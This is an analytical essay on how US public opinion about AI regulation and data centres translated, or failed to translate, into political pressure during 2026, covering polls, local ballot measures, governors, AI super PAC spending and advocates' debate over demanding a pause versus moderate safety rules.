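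Republican voters give the best hint of how much a "major factor" counts. Most of them told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republicans. CBS News says that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But some of these opponents may have already turned against President Trump over prices or the Iran war, and the exit polls cannot distinguish them from any who voted Democratic because of data centres.

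Congressional staff expect voters to rank AI low among issues, as voters do in the ranking polls. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. Their answers match what voters told Echelon two months later. Aides may still underestimate how many people support AI rules, but this result fits the rival explanation that policymakers are cautious because they expect few votes to depend on AI.

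### AI's rise as a priority in 2026

The share of Americans who chose AI as one of their five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, according to Navigator Research. This was the largest increase for any issue Navigator tested that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but many more people chose inflation and living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) or healthcare (41%).

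In the same October poll, majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation of AI, and only 12% of all respondents wanted less. Over those ten months, the share of people who named AI as a priority tripled, while overall support for more regulation grew by only a tenth, to 66%. This is good news for advocates of regulation, because most people already supported it but few saw AI as a priority. Still, more than two thirds of those who wanted more regulation, or at least 45% of Americans, did not put AI among their top five priorities.

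Gallup's open question about the single most important problem shows no similar rise. The two results could both be right if AI moved from about tenth to fifth on many people's lists, because answers to Gallup's question wouldn't show that change. Other issues stayed ahead until the election. On 29 October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

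More people may also be starting to see AI as a threat to themselves. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Navigator found that 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or negative about the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident.

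Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) describes a poll of 3,000 midterm voters, who preferred the progressive position to the conservative one by double digits on AI, healthcare, corruption, the Iran war and even immigration. These leads show which side voters favored on each issue, but not whether the issue motivated them to vote, so the report is weaker evidence of how much voters cared about AI than its title suggests.

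### Whether weak opinions matter

The low priority people give AI also casts doubt on whether they support stronger measures. People who have hardly thought about AI may make up an answer when a pollster asks, as about a third of Cincinnati residents did when asked about a law that did not exist. They lose nothing by giving such an answer and may not remember it on election day, so a legislator could reasonably ignore it or expect the industry's advertising to reverse it.

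This objection is weaker for data centres than for a pause or testing rules, which few people come across outside a survey. Buchanan said that some people in his focus groups were still hard to win over after hearing that data centres power GPS navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked well and asked why more data centres were needed. People who can answer a counterargument probably hold a real opinion, although a few focus groups cannot show how common such people are.

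Advocates reply that salience can rise quickly. Elmore wrote in June 2026 that AI safety experts had dismissed a pause as not salient, yet barely three years later Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion or guns. Polls from that month only partly support her. In Echelon's survey, 2% picked abortion as the biggest issue and 1% picked AI, but AI led 4% to 2% when second choices were included. In Gallup's poll, 1% named abortion, fewer than half a percent named technology, and nobody named guns.

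Outranking abortion and guns doesn't show that AI is a high priority, because both are near the bottom of these lists. But the comparison still supports Elmore's argument. Politicians take great care over abortion and guns, even though very few people name either as the country's biggest problem, because the voters who do care may decide on that issue alone. AI could come to matter politically in the same way without ever ranking near the top.

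Gallup's records support her view that public concern can rise quickly. The share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February 2026 to 8% in April, and mentions of economic problems rose from 31% in November 2007 to 86% in February 2009. However, a war and a financial crisis caused those increases, not a campaign. Attention can also fade quickly. Mentions of immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, then fell to 11% by April. Advocates who hope for a similar jump are in effect waiting for an event, such as a serious AI accident or a wave of layoffs, and they would need to have a bill ready when it happened.

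Politicians may also fear opinions that voters do not yet act on. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators consider how inattentive voters would react if a challenger told them about a vote. The risk to a legislator is greatest when people can see a harm, trace it to something the government did, and find out what their own representative did about it. Data centres fit this description well because residents can see the building and look up which officials approved it. A vote against safety testing is harder to use in a campaign until an untested system causes harm, but then it could be very damaging to the legislator who cast it.

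The 2026 campaign offers some evidence that politicians think this way. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several campaigns, said in Newsweek's webinar that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. According to Mills, Mamo saw this as a sign of public resistance but had not seen the governors' private polls.

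Britschgi concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set a Democrat apart. If he is right, public opinion changed what candidates promised without changing many votes, and a poll about what drove people's votes wouldn't show this influence. But the message may just have been weak. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were doing poorly with voters.

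### Which risks move people to act

Most people in other countries do not put AI first either. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people see AI less as a problem in itself than as part of what makes their lives more pressured and less stable.

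They then tested which dangers would motivate people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online panels each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

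Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well, and their results varied least with the exact wording. Messages about weapons had a modest effect. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary is therefore overstated when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

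Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could change the ranking. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's ranking. People picked the theme's other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. The test also measured which messages people preferred, and nobody had to sign or send anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk does badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. The experiment did not test these explanations, but search data give some support to the last one. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and other widely reported warnings, and rose only in late August 2025, after news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

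In Navigator's October poll, 44% of people put safety and security in their top two concerns, more than any other concern. The effects on the economy and on society each got 35%. This seems to contradict the finding, but the safety category included scams and cyberattacks as well as AI threatening humanity, so someone worried only about online fraud would also have chosen it.

Advocates of strict rules on advanced AI have reason to care whether concern about jobs and children carries over to larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that mobilising people on everyday concerns will make them care more about AI and create demand for measures against its risks more generally. Their message test cannot show whether this would happen, and a parent who writes to Congress about chatbots might be satisfied with parental controls. Jobs have a further weakness as a theme because people in focus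 groups cared deeply about work but rarely connected AI's threat to jobs with politics, and often thought that it was up to them to retrain.

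## Whether stated support becomes political pressure

In 2026 opposition to data centres changed what several governors did and what dozens of towns allowed. Most of the advocates' polls are about the safety of advanced AI, on which the federal government had obtained only voluntary promises from companies by early December. Public opinion has had the most effect where people wanted to stop something, which is much easier in American politics than passing a law.

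### How often policy follows the majority

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and compared it with what the state had enacted. A state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents favoured it, yet policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. Both results could hold if, for example, states tended to adopt a policy only once 65% of residents wanted it. Gaining support would then help, but a majority of 55% would still lose.

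Policy matched opinion more often on issues that got more news coverage, so public attention helps majorities get their way. Interest groups had more effect on whether policy ended up to the left or the right of what residents wanted than on how often the majority lost. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies win most reliably on technical issues that few voters follow. AI safety testing was such an issue until recently, and may still be one.

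The best-known study of federal policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), is more pessimistic. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. It did so about 30% of the time when a narrow majority was in favour, and about 43% of the time when 80% were. They also estimated the separate influence of average citizens, people near the top of the income scale and organised interest groups, and found almost none for average citizens.

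Critics dispute that last finding. Rich and middle-income people gave such similar answers that their influence is hard to separate. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which average citizens had influence and showed that Gilens and Page's method could miss much of it.

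Neither criticism changes the low rate at which popular proposals succeed. A federal bill can be stopped in committee, in either chamber or by the president. Compulsory safety testing had 71% support in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Going by Gilens and Page's figures, a policy that popular has between a 30% and a 43% chance of adoption within four years. That is only a rough guide, since the data end in 2002 and parties in Congress have moved further apart since.

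Veto points favour whoever defends the status quo. They hinder advocates of strict AI rules who want a federal law, but help them when the industry wants Congress to override state laws.

### Why factory farming is a warning

People who work on AI safety often cite animal farming as a reason not to trust polls about a pause. In 2017, Sentience Institute found that 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Nearly all Americans eat meat, so many supporters must have been buying the products they said they would ban. Rethink Priorities later ran its own versions of the survey and found support close to 15%.

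Several places have since voted on farm animal measures.

| Place and year | Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Minimum space for some farm animals, including those whose meat or eggs come from other states | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Similar rules | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Phase out factory farming | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large animal farms | 15% |
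| Berkeley, California, 2024 | Ban factory farms | Over 60% |

Denver is well to the left of the country, and its ban would mainly have closed one lamb plant with about 160 workers, but the ban still got less support than in the national poll. In Sonoma, where farming is a large part of the local economy, voters rejected the ban by more than five to one. Berkeley passed its ban but had no factory farms to close. The rules on space won easily, although they raised prices. As with AI in the June survey, people backed standards by wide margins and mostly rejected bans when a milder position was available.

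The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI advocates. A farming ban would affect meat eaters at every meal, whereas a pause on more powerful AI takes away nothing that people already have. People may also tell pollsters they oppose factory farming because they feel they ought to. Rethink Priorities looked briefly for this tendency in answers about an AI pause and found no sign of it in either direction. Both differences suggest that support for a pause would shrink less than support for closing slaughterhouses did. But it could still shrink a good deal, since opponents would campaign on the medicines and jobs voters would be giving up.

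### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

Advocates' favourite example of public opinion prevailing is the July 2025 vote in which the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. By then, the moratorium's supporters had changed it so that a state that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to the Cobb County Courier. The political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who wrote the article had found in April that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, as did 54% of Republicans. They wrote that lawmakers were in line with the public, but left open what had motivated the lawmakers.

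The 99 to 1 margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. The turning point came when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed out of a five-year version a day after agreeing to it with Cruz. She said it could weaken protections for children online and for musicians, whose voices Tennessee protects by law from AI imitation. Country music is a big industry in her state, and children's groups had been campaigning against the moratorium for weeks. A petition from Common Sense Media had more than 60,000 names.

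Most of the pressure therefore came from organised groups and state governments. Public opinion probably helped, because senators did not have to worry that voters would punish them for letting states regulate AI. Opponents of the moratorium also had the easier task, since they only had to stop a change.

Efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the 2025 vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Six months later, preemption was back in the House, this time with a Democratic co-author. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which one safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Co-writing the bill would have been a considerable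 risk for Trahan if she thought the 2025 vote showed that the public was determined to protect state laws.

### Polls for candidates in close races

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports two online surveys of likely voters in places where politicians should be most afraid of losing votes. The institute polled 2,830 people in ten closely fought House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 people in eight states with Senate races in February. In both surveys, 81% chose guardrails on AI. Only 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states chose no regulation.

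These surveys are more useful to a legislator than national polls, though they still combine results from many places. If the ten districts had equal samples, each had about 283 respondents and, based on the institute's 2.4-point margin of error for the whole survey, a margin of nearly eight points. That is precise enough to establish that more voters favored guardrails than no regulation in every district, unless one was very unusual. The figures are almost the same as the 78% to 8% in the institute's national survey in June, so voters in close races seem to have similar views to other voters.

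The comparison between guardrails and no regulation was, however, the easiest one for the institute's side in the June survey too, and few candidates were campaigning against any regulation. The release also omits how many people would have changed their vote over AI. A campaign manager could conclude from it that endorsing guardrails was safe, but not that failing to endorse them was dangerous. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the institute's sister lobbying group, said the results showed "why we need AI legislation now".

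Congress did not pass an AI safety bill before the election. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported at the end of September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November was a "relatively toothless" one on what AI costs electricity customers. People noticed that cost in their monthly bills. Eight months after the battleground polls, with control of both chambers at stake, 81% support had not led Congress to advance a safety bill.

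### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes on data centres gave much clearer results. Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures on 3 November ballots in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

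Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 measures in favour of data centres, seven of which were non-binding statements of support. Two of the approved measures were also non-binding, so nine of opponents' 40 victories came in votes without legal force.

These places are also not a representative sample of the country. Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 measures, according to Bonatesta's list. Many local measures reach the ballot because residents angry about a developer's arrival collect signatures, while a town that would welcome a data centre has little reason to hold a vote. The defeat of the 13 favourable measures is harder to attribute to this selection, since some of them, such as four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, would have removed an obstacle to actual projects. Surveys also found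 wide opposition beyond these towns. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their own area.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at Newsweek's webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed restrictions, Mills reported. Such a small difference is unusual for a policy on which the parties' politicians have moved apart. When Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centres from one (sceptic) to five (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh.

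Unlike the slaughterhouse bans, these measures kept their support through a real campaign. The difference is probably in who bears the losses. Closing Denver's slaughterhouse would have put people in the city out of work, while keeping out a data centre spares residents the noise, the demand for water and perhaps a higher electricity bill, and they can still use AI on their phones. The town loses tax revenue, but few residents see that money directly. A national pause lies between the two cases, because the losses would be small for each member of the public but large for a few rich companies.

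### What governors did

Politicians responded to public opinion on data centres well before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had supported data centres, but *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists restrictions he imposed as the election approached. In June he directed regulators to make data centres pay for the energy infrastructure they use. In August he halted approvals for new grid connections while regulators audited proposed projects, and he later told them to pause new permits until the audits were finished. Texas has more data centre capacity, running and under construction, than any other state.

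Abbott's orders are about as strong as evidence of political pressure gets. He issued them in an election year, against a growing industry and the preference of a president from his own party, and they matched voters' complaints. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his tough talk "nothing more than an election year stunt", which also attributes it to the election. She beat him after promising a moratorium on construction and an end to tax breaks for large developers.

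Wisconsin had a similar case with the parties reversed. David Crowley, a Democrat, won after changing his position. He first opposed any moratorium, then supported one after coming under pressure from his Republican opponent, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

It is much less certain that data centres decided who won. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans and also won both chambers of Congress. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes their victories to the cost of living, the Iran war and Trump's unpopularity, and cites data centres as a further factor. ABC News says data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. Abbott's defeat suggests that a Republican governor would have been in trouble in 2026 whatever he thought of data centres.

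Only about 1% of voters told Cygnal that AI had driven their vote, but campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press had called supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Candidates evidently thought the issue could lose them votes. Politicians who can't tell which voters will change sides have reason to accommodate all of them, especially when that requires few concessions.

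OpenAI responded two days after the election by publishing new commitments to the communities where it builds and asking lawmakers for clear rules. The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said it expected the winners to try to keep their promises of a moratorium, and it warned of lost tax revenue.

### What data centre votes show about advanced AI

The winners' promises about data centres had little to do with the dangers of AI models. Amy Acton, the governor-elect of Ohio, wants a moratorium unless developers pay all their utility costs, use union labour and meet environmental standards. Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a pause in Georgia to study the effects on electricity bills, communities and the environment. A company that met all these conditions could still train any AI model in its data centre.

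Voters' reasons were mostly local too. Barrett (2026) writes in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* that voters made their power bills an election issue. In Texas, Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their water supplies. He considered his promise to fight data centres critical to his victory.

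At the webinar, Persily argued that wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw data centres, without dismissing their complaints about bills and water. People in focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. This result suggests a general dislike of powerful companies as much as a view about AI.

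There is better evidence that opposition to data centres and demand for AI regulation are separate opinions. Between Annenberg's two survey waves in 2026, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points while demand for AI regulation hardly moved. If fear of AI were the main reason for opposing data centres, both should have risen.

An advocate of a slowdown could answer that motives don't matter. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, and a county that bans data centres to protect its water also makes that power slightly harder to get. In principle, enough local bans would slow AI development even if nobody had voted for that. The bans are far from having that effect. In the first half of 2026, a record 7,481 megawatts of data centre capacity was under construction in eight large North American markets, nearly 25% more than a year earlier. A company that loses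 a vote in one Ohio township can look for land in the next county or another state. Statewide moratoriums in Texas, Ohio and Georgia would be harder to avoid, though the governors may need their legislatures to agree.

Such a slowdown would also be a poor substitute for safety rules. It would delay careful and careless developers alike, and the pressure for it would ease as soon as companies paid for their own electricity. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic communications adviser, warned against treating the local results as a national mandate, since parts of the country want the investment.

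### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry had expected to apply political pressure of its own. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

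The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost despite his well-known record on AI and Public First's nearly twofold spending advantage. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and held much the same position as Bores.

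After that the industry largely kept away from close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network on 26 October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, the elites who misjudged public opinion on AI were in the industry.

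Another explanation for the money that went to safe seats is that political committees often give to candidates who are going to win anyway, to earn goodwill and a good record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future resembles. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Caution about public anger and ordinary lobbying would both lead a network to spend in safe seats, though the wish for goodwill does not by itself explain why Leading the Future left so much unspent.

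The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, and another pro-industry committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Florida's 25th District, Public First, the rival network, spent $857,426 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Since Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute lost, the swing against their party explains these results better than voters' views on AI do.

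The defeats may matter to politicians whatever caused them. A network like this works mainly through fear, because a legislator who expects millions of dollars in attack ads may drop a bill before the network spends anything. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his Senate seat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators now have less reason to fear that backing AI rules will end their careers, although this does not in itself give them a reason to back the rules.

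### Federal action since September

At the end of September 2026, six companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House. In early October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, the chairs met the signatories, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and for reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

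Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, notes that the accord is nonbinding. A company can therefore miss a deadline without breaking the law. Outside audits are more than the administration had asked for before, and if the auditors publish their findings, Congress could later make the audits compulsory.

Public opinion plausibly influenced the timing of the accord. The administration had favoured light regulation, but its former adviser had warned in May that Republican voters were not convinced, and the accord came five weeks before an election. Opinion does not explain why the government chose voluntary review, since 65% of respondents in the June survey wanted required government review of advanced AI and 22% preferred voluntary review. Other motives fit that choice better. Companies that sign a voluntary accord may hope to avoid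 a law, and a president who doesn't want to regulate can say that he has acted. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests that national security mattered too.

On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). By then, his party had lost both chambers of Congress and voters had rejected data centres almost everywhere they were on the ballot. He may have concluded that AI did not cost Republicans the election, and polls on what drove people's votes would support that. He also can't run again, so voters have less influence over him than over a governor like Abbott.

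The Sanders and Casar bill, introduced in September, is at the other extreme. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Despite the 68% support in the poll that Common Dreams reported, the bill is not close to passing. Its existence is also not good evidence of public pressure, because Sanders has opposed large corporations for his whole career and is in little danger of losing his seat. The polls probably made the bill easier to introduce and defend. Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. He may have judged that even a Democratic House would not pass the whole bill.

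The new Congress meets in January, and many of its members want to regulate AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes an appetite for "heavy-handed" rules but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto, which he thinks should push Congress towards a light-touch law. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, counting two independents who sit with them. They needed to gain 20 seats to reach 67 on their own, and they gained at least seven.

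A law on safety testing therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Advocates can point to polls in which most Republicans want testing, but Trump can back primary rivals against Republican legislators who oppose him. A veto would at least make responsibility easy to trace. Until now, members of Congress could let AI bills die in committee without casting a vote that anyone would remember. If a testing bill passes both chambers in 2027 and Trump rejects it, every Republican will have to vote on the override, and challengers in 2028 can use that vote against them.

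## Whether public support justifies asking for more

Advocates who move from "the public agrees" to "we should demand a pause or a ban" also assume that public support extends to that particular demand, that it would survive a campaign against it, and that making the demand would not reduce their influence with the people who decide. The first assumption fails for a general ban, which loses heavily to mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. The evidence on campaigns is mixed, because support for limits on data centres held up when people voted, while support for gun background checks and slaughterhouse bans shrank. Nobody has measured the effect on advocates' influence, which is the point they disagree about most.

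### The case for larger demands

Elmore bases her argument on how quickly accepted opinion can change. She recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported same-sex marriage in 2000, and she thinks most people soon forget they ever held such views. She sees the same thing happening with AI. In June 2026, the former senator Mitt Romney called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority. She writes that the White House used export controls that month to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and she counts this as a partial pause.

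These examples support Elmore's claim that a pause is no longer unthinkable, but they have little to do with polls. Campaigners for same-sex marriage started when most Americans opposed it. Their success is a reason to persist with an unpopular demand, so it would support asking for a pause just as well if a pause polled badly. The White House used powers it already had, and Elmore doesn't suggest that voters had asked it to.

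Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases his case on private conversations. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who fear that AI will kill everyone to say so plainly, even if they work in policy. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

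His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public.

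Seven is a small number, and praising a book is much less risky than voting for a ban. The private praise suggests that some members of Congress take the danger more seriously than they let on, but still consider that view outside the Overton window. Soares's advice is also more about candour than about demands, so someone could follow it by telling a senator that AI may kill everyone and then asking her for a testing bill.

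Soares thinks people would find that combination suspicious. When friends of his were drafting SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required yearly safety reports, he advised them to mention the threat of extinction explicitly. The bill did not, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson from politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described AI rules as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He asks why people who really expected everyone to die would propose annual reports. He admits the episode fits both views.

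Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, also argues mainly from meetings with policymakers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that lobbies officials on AI safety, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. He ranks policymakers by whether they know that serious people see a big problem (level 0), are convinced that AI threatens humanity's survival (level 1), push for safety (level 2), or do so even when they have to give something up (level 3). He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached level 0.

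Segerie counts 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He puts only about three members at level 3. He writes that the overall count has grown from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every five and a half months. That rate is inconsistent with a total of 40, because even a count of one in early 2023 would have grown to more than 100 by July 2026. The count also measures support for strict rules only loosely, since it could include a member who mentions AGI only to argue that America must build it before China does.

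Segerie treats convincing officials and getting voters to punish inaction as mostly separate tasks, and he writes almost entirely about the first. He accepts that very few people name AI as one of the country's main problems, so his argument doesn't depend on a public majority. It doesn't lead to a particular demand either, but he wants advocates to agree on one and thinks the agreement might matter more than the choice. He expects progress to take repetition, and cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

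Soares's best evidence for asking for more comes from Canada, where one campaigner from the group ControlAI persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement on the danger. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Signing the statement did not commit members to vote for a bill, but it was more than Soares's private admirers in Congress were willing to do.

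### The case for moderate demands

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, recommends learning from people who block housebuilding but seldom say they oppose housing. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, for example, asks for development that spares the countryside, and the planning system it helped to shape in the 1940s grants permission sparingly. Clare suggests similarly asking for independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for workers whom AI displaces. Companies would have to prove that a new model was safe before releasing it, so models they couldn't prove safe would stay unreleased without anyone having called for a pause.

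Polls gave this approach some support. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 70% of Americans thought AI should be regulated much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 51% supported a pause.

The housing comparison has weaknesses. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops attacked those technologies by name and still won bans in several countries. Builders are much weaker than AI companies, and no government worries that a rival will overtake it in housing. Soares's complaint also applies, because officials may notice that a group asking for audits really wants a halt.

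Others worry that a group can use up its political capital, meaning its credibility. Once a group has called for a pause, opponents can quote that call whenever the group asks for something smaller, and tell legislators that its real aim is to give up America's lead over China. Segerie concedes part of this. He says CeSIA gets into some technical and diplomatic meetings because officials see it as a serious organisation, and that pure campaign groups can make only limited progress in international institutions.

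He would have some groups negotiate inside and others campaign outside. That protects the insiders only if legislators can tell the two apart. He also thinks caution has gone too far. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission they drafted for an international consultation, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it.

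*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) uses SB 1047 to argue that moderation gains nothing. The bill covered only very large or costly models and required safety plans, yearly outside audits, whistleblower protections and a way to shut a model down in an emergency. AI companies fought it anyway, so the post calls for a mass movement that would make a pause a serious option. It sees potential for such a movement in polls where 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. But distrust of government is an awkward basis for a policy that would give the government control over AI.

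Later events also weaken the argument. A year after his veto, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York then passed the RAISE Act. Moderate demands have thus produced laws on advanced AI, while the demand for a pause has not. Elmore could answer that SB 1047 made SB 53 look reasonable, the effect she predicted a failed demand would have.

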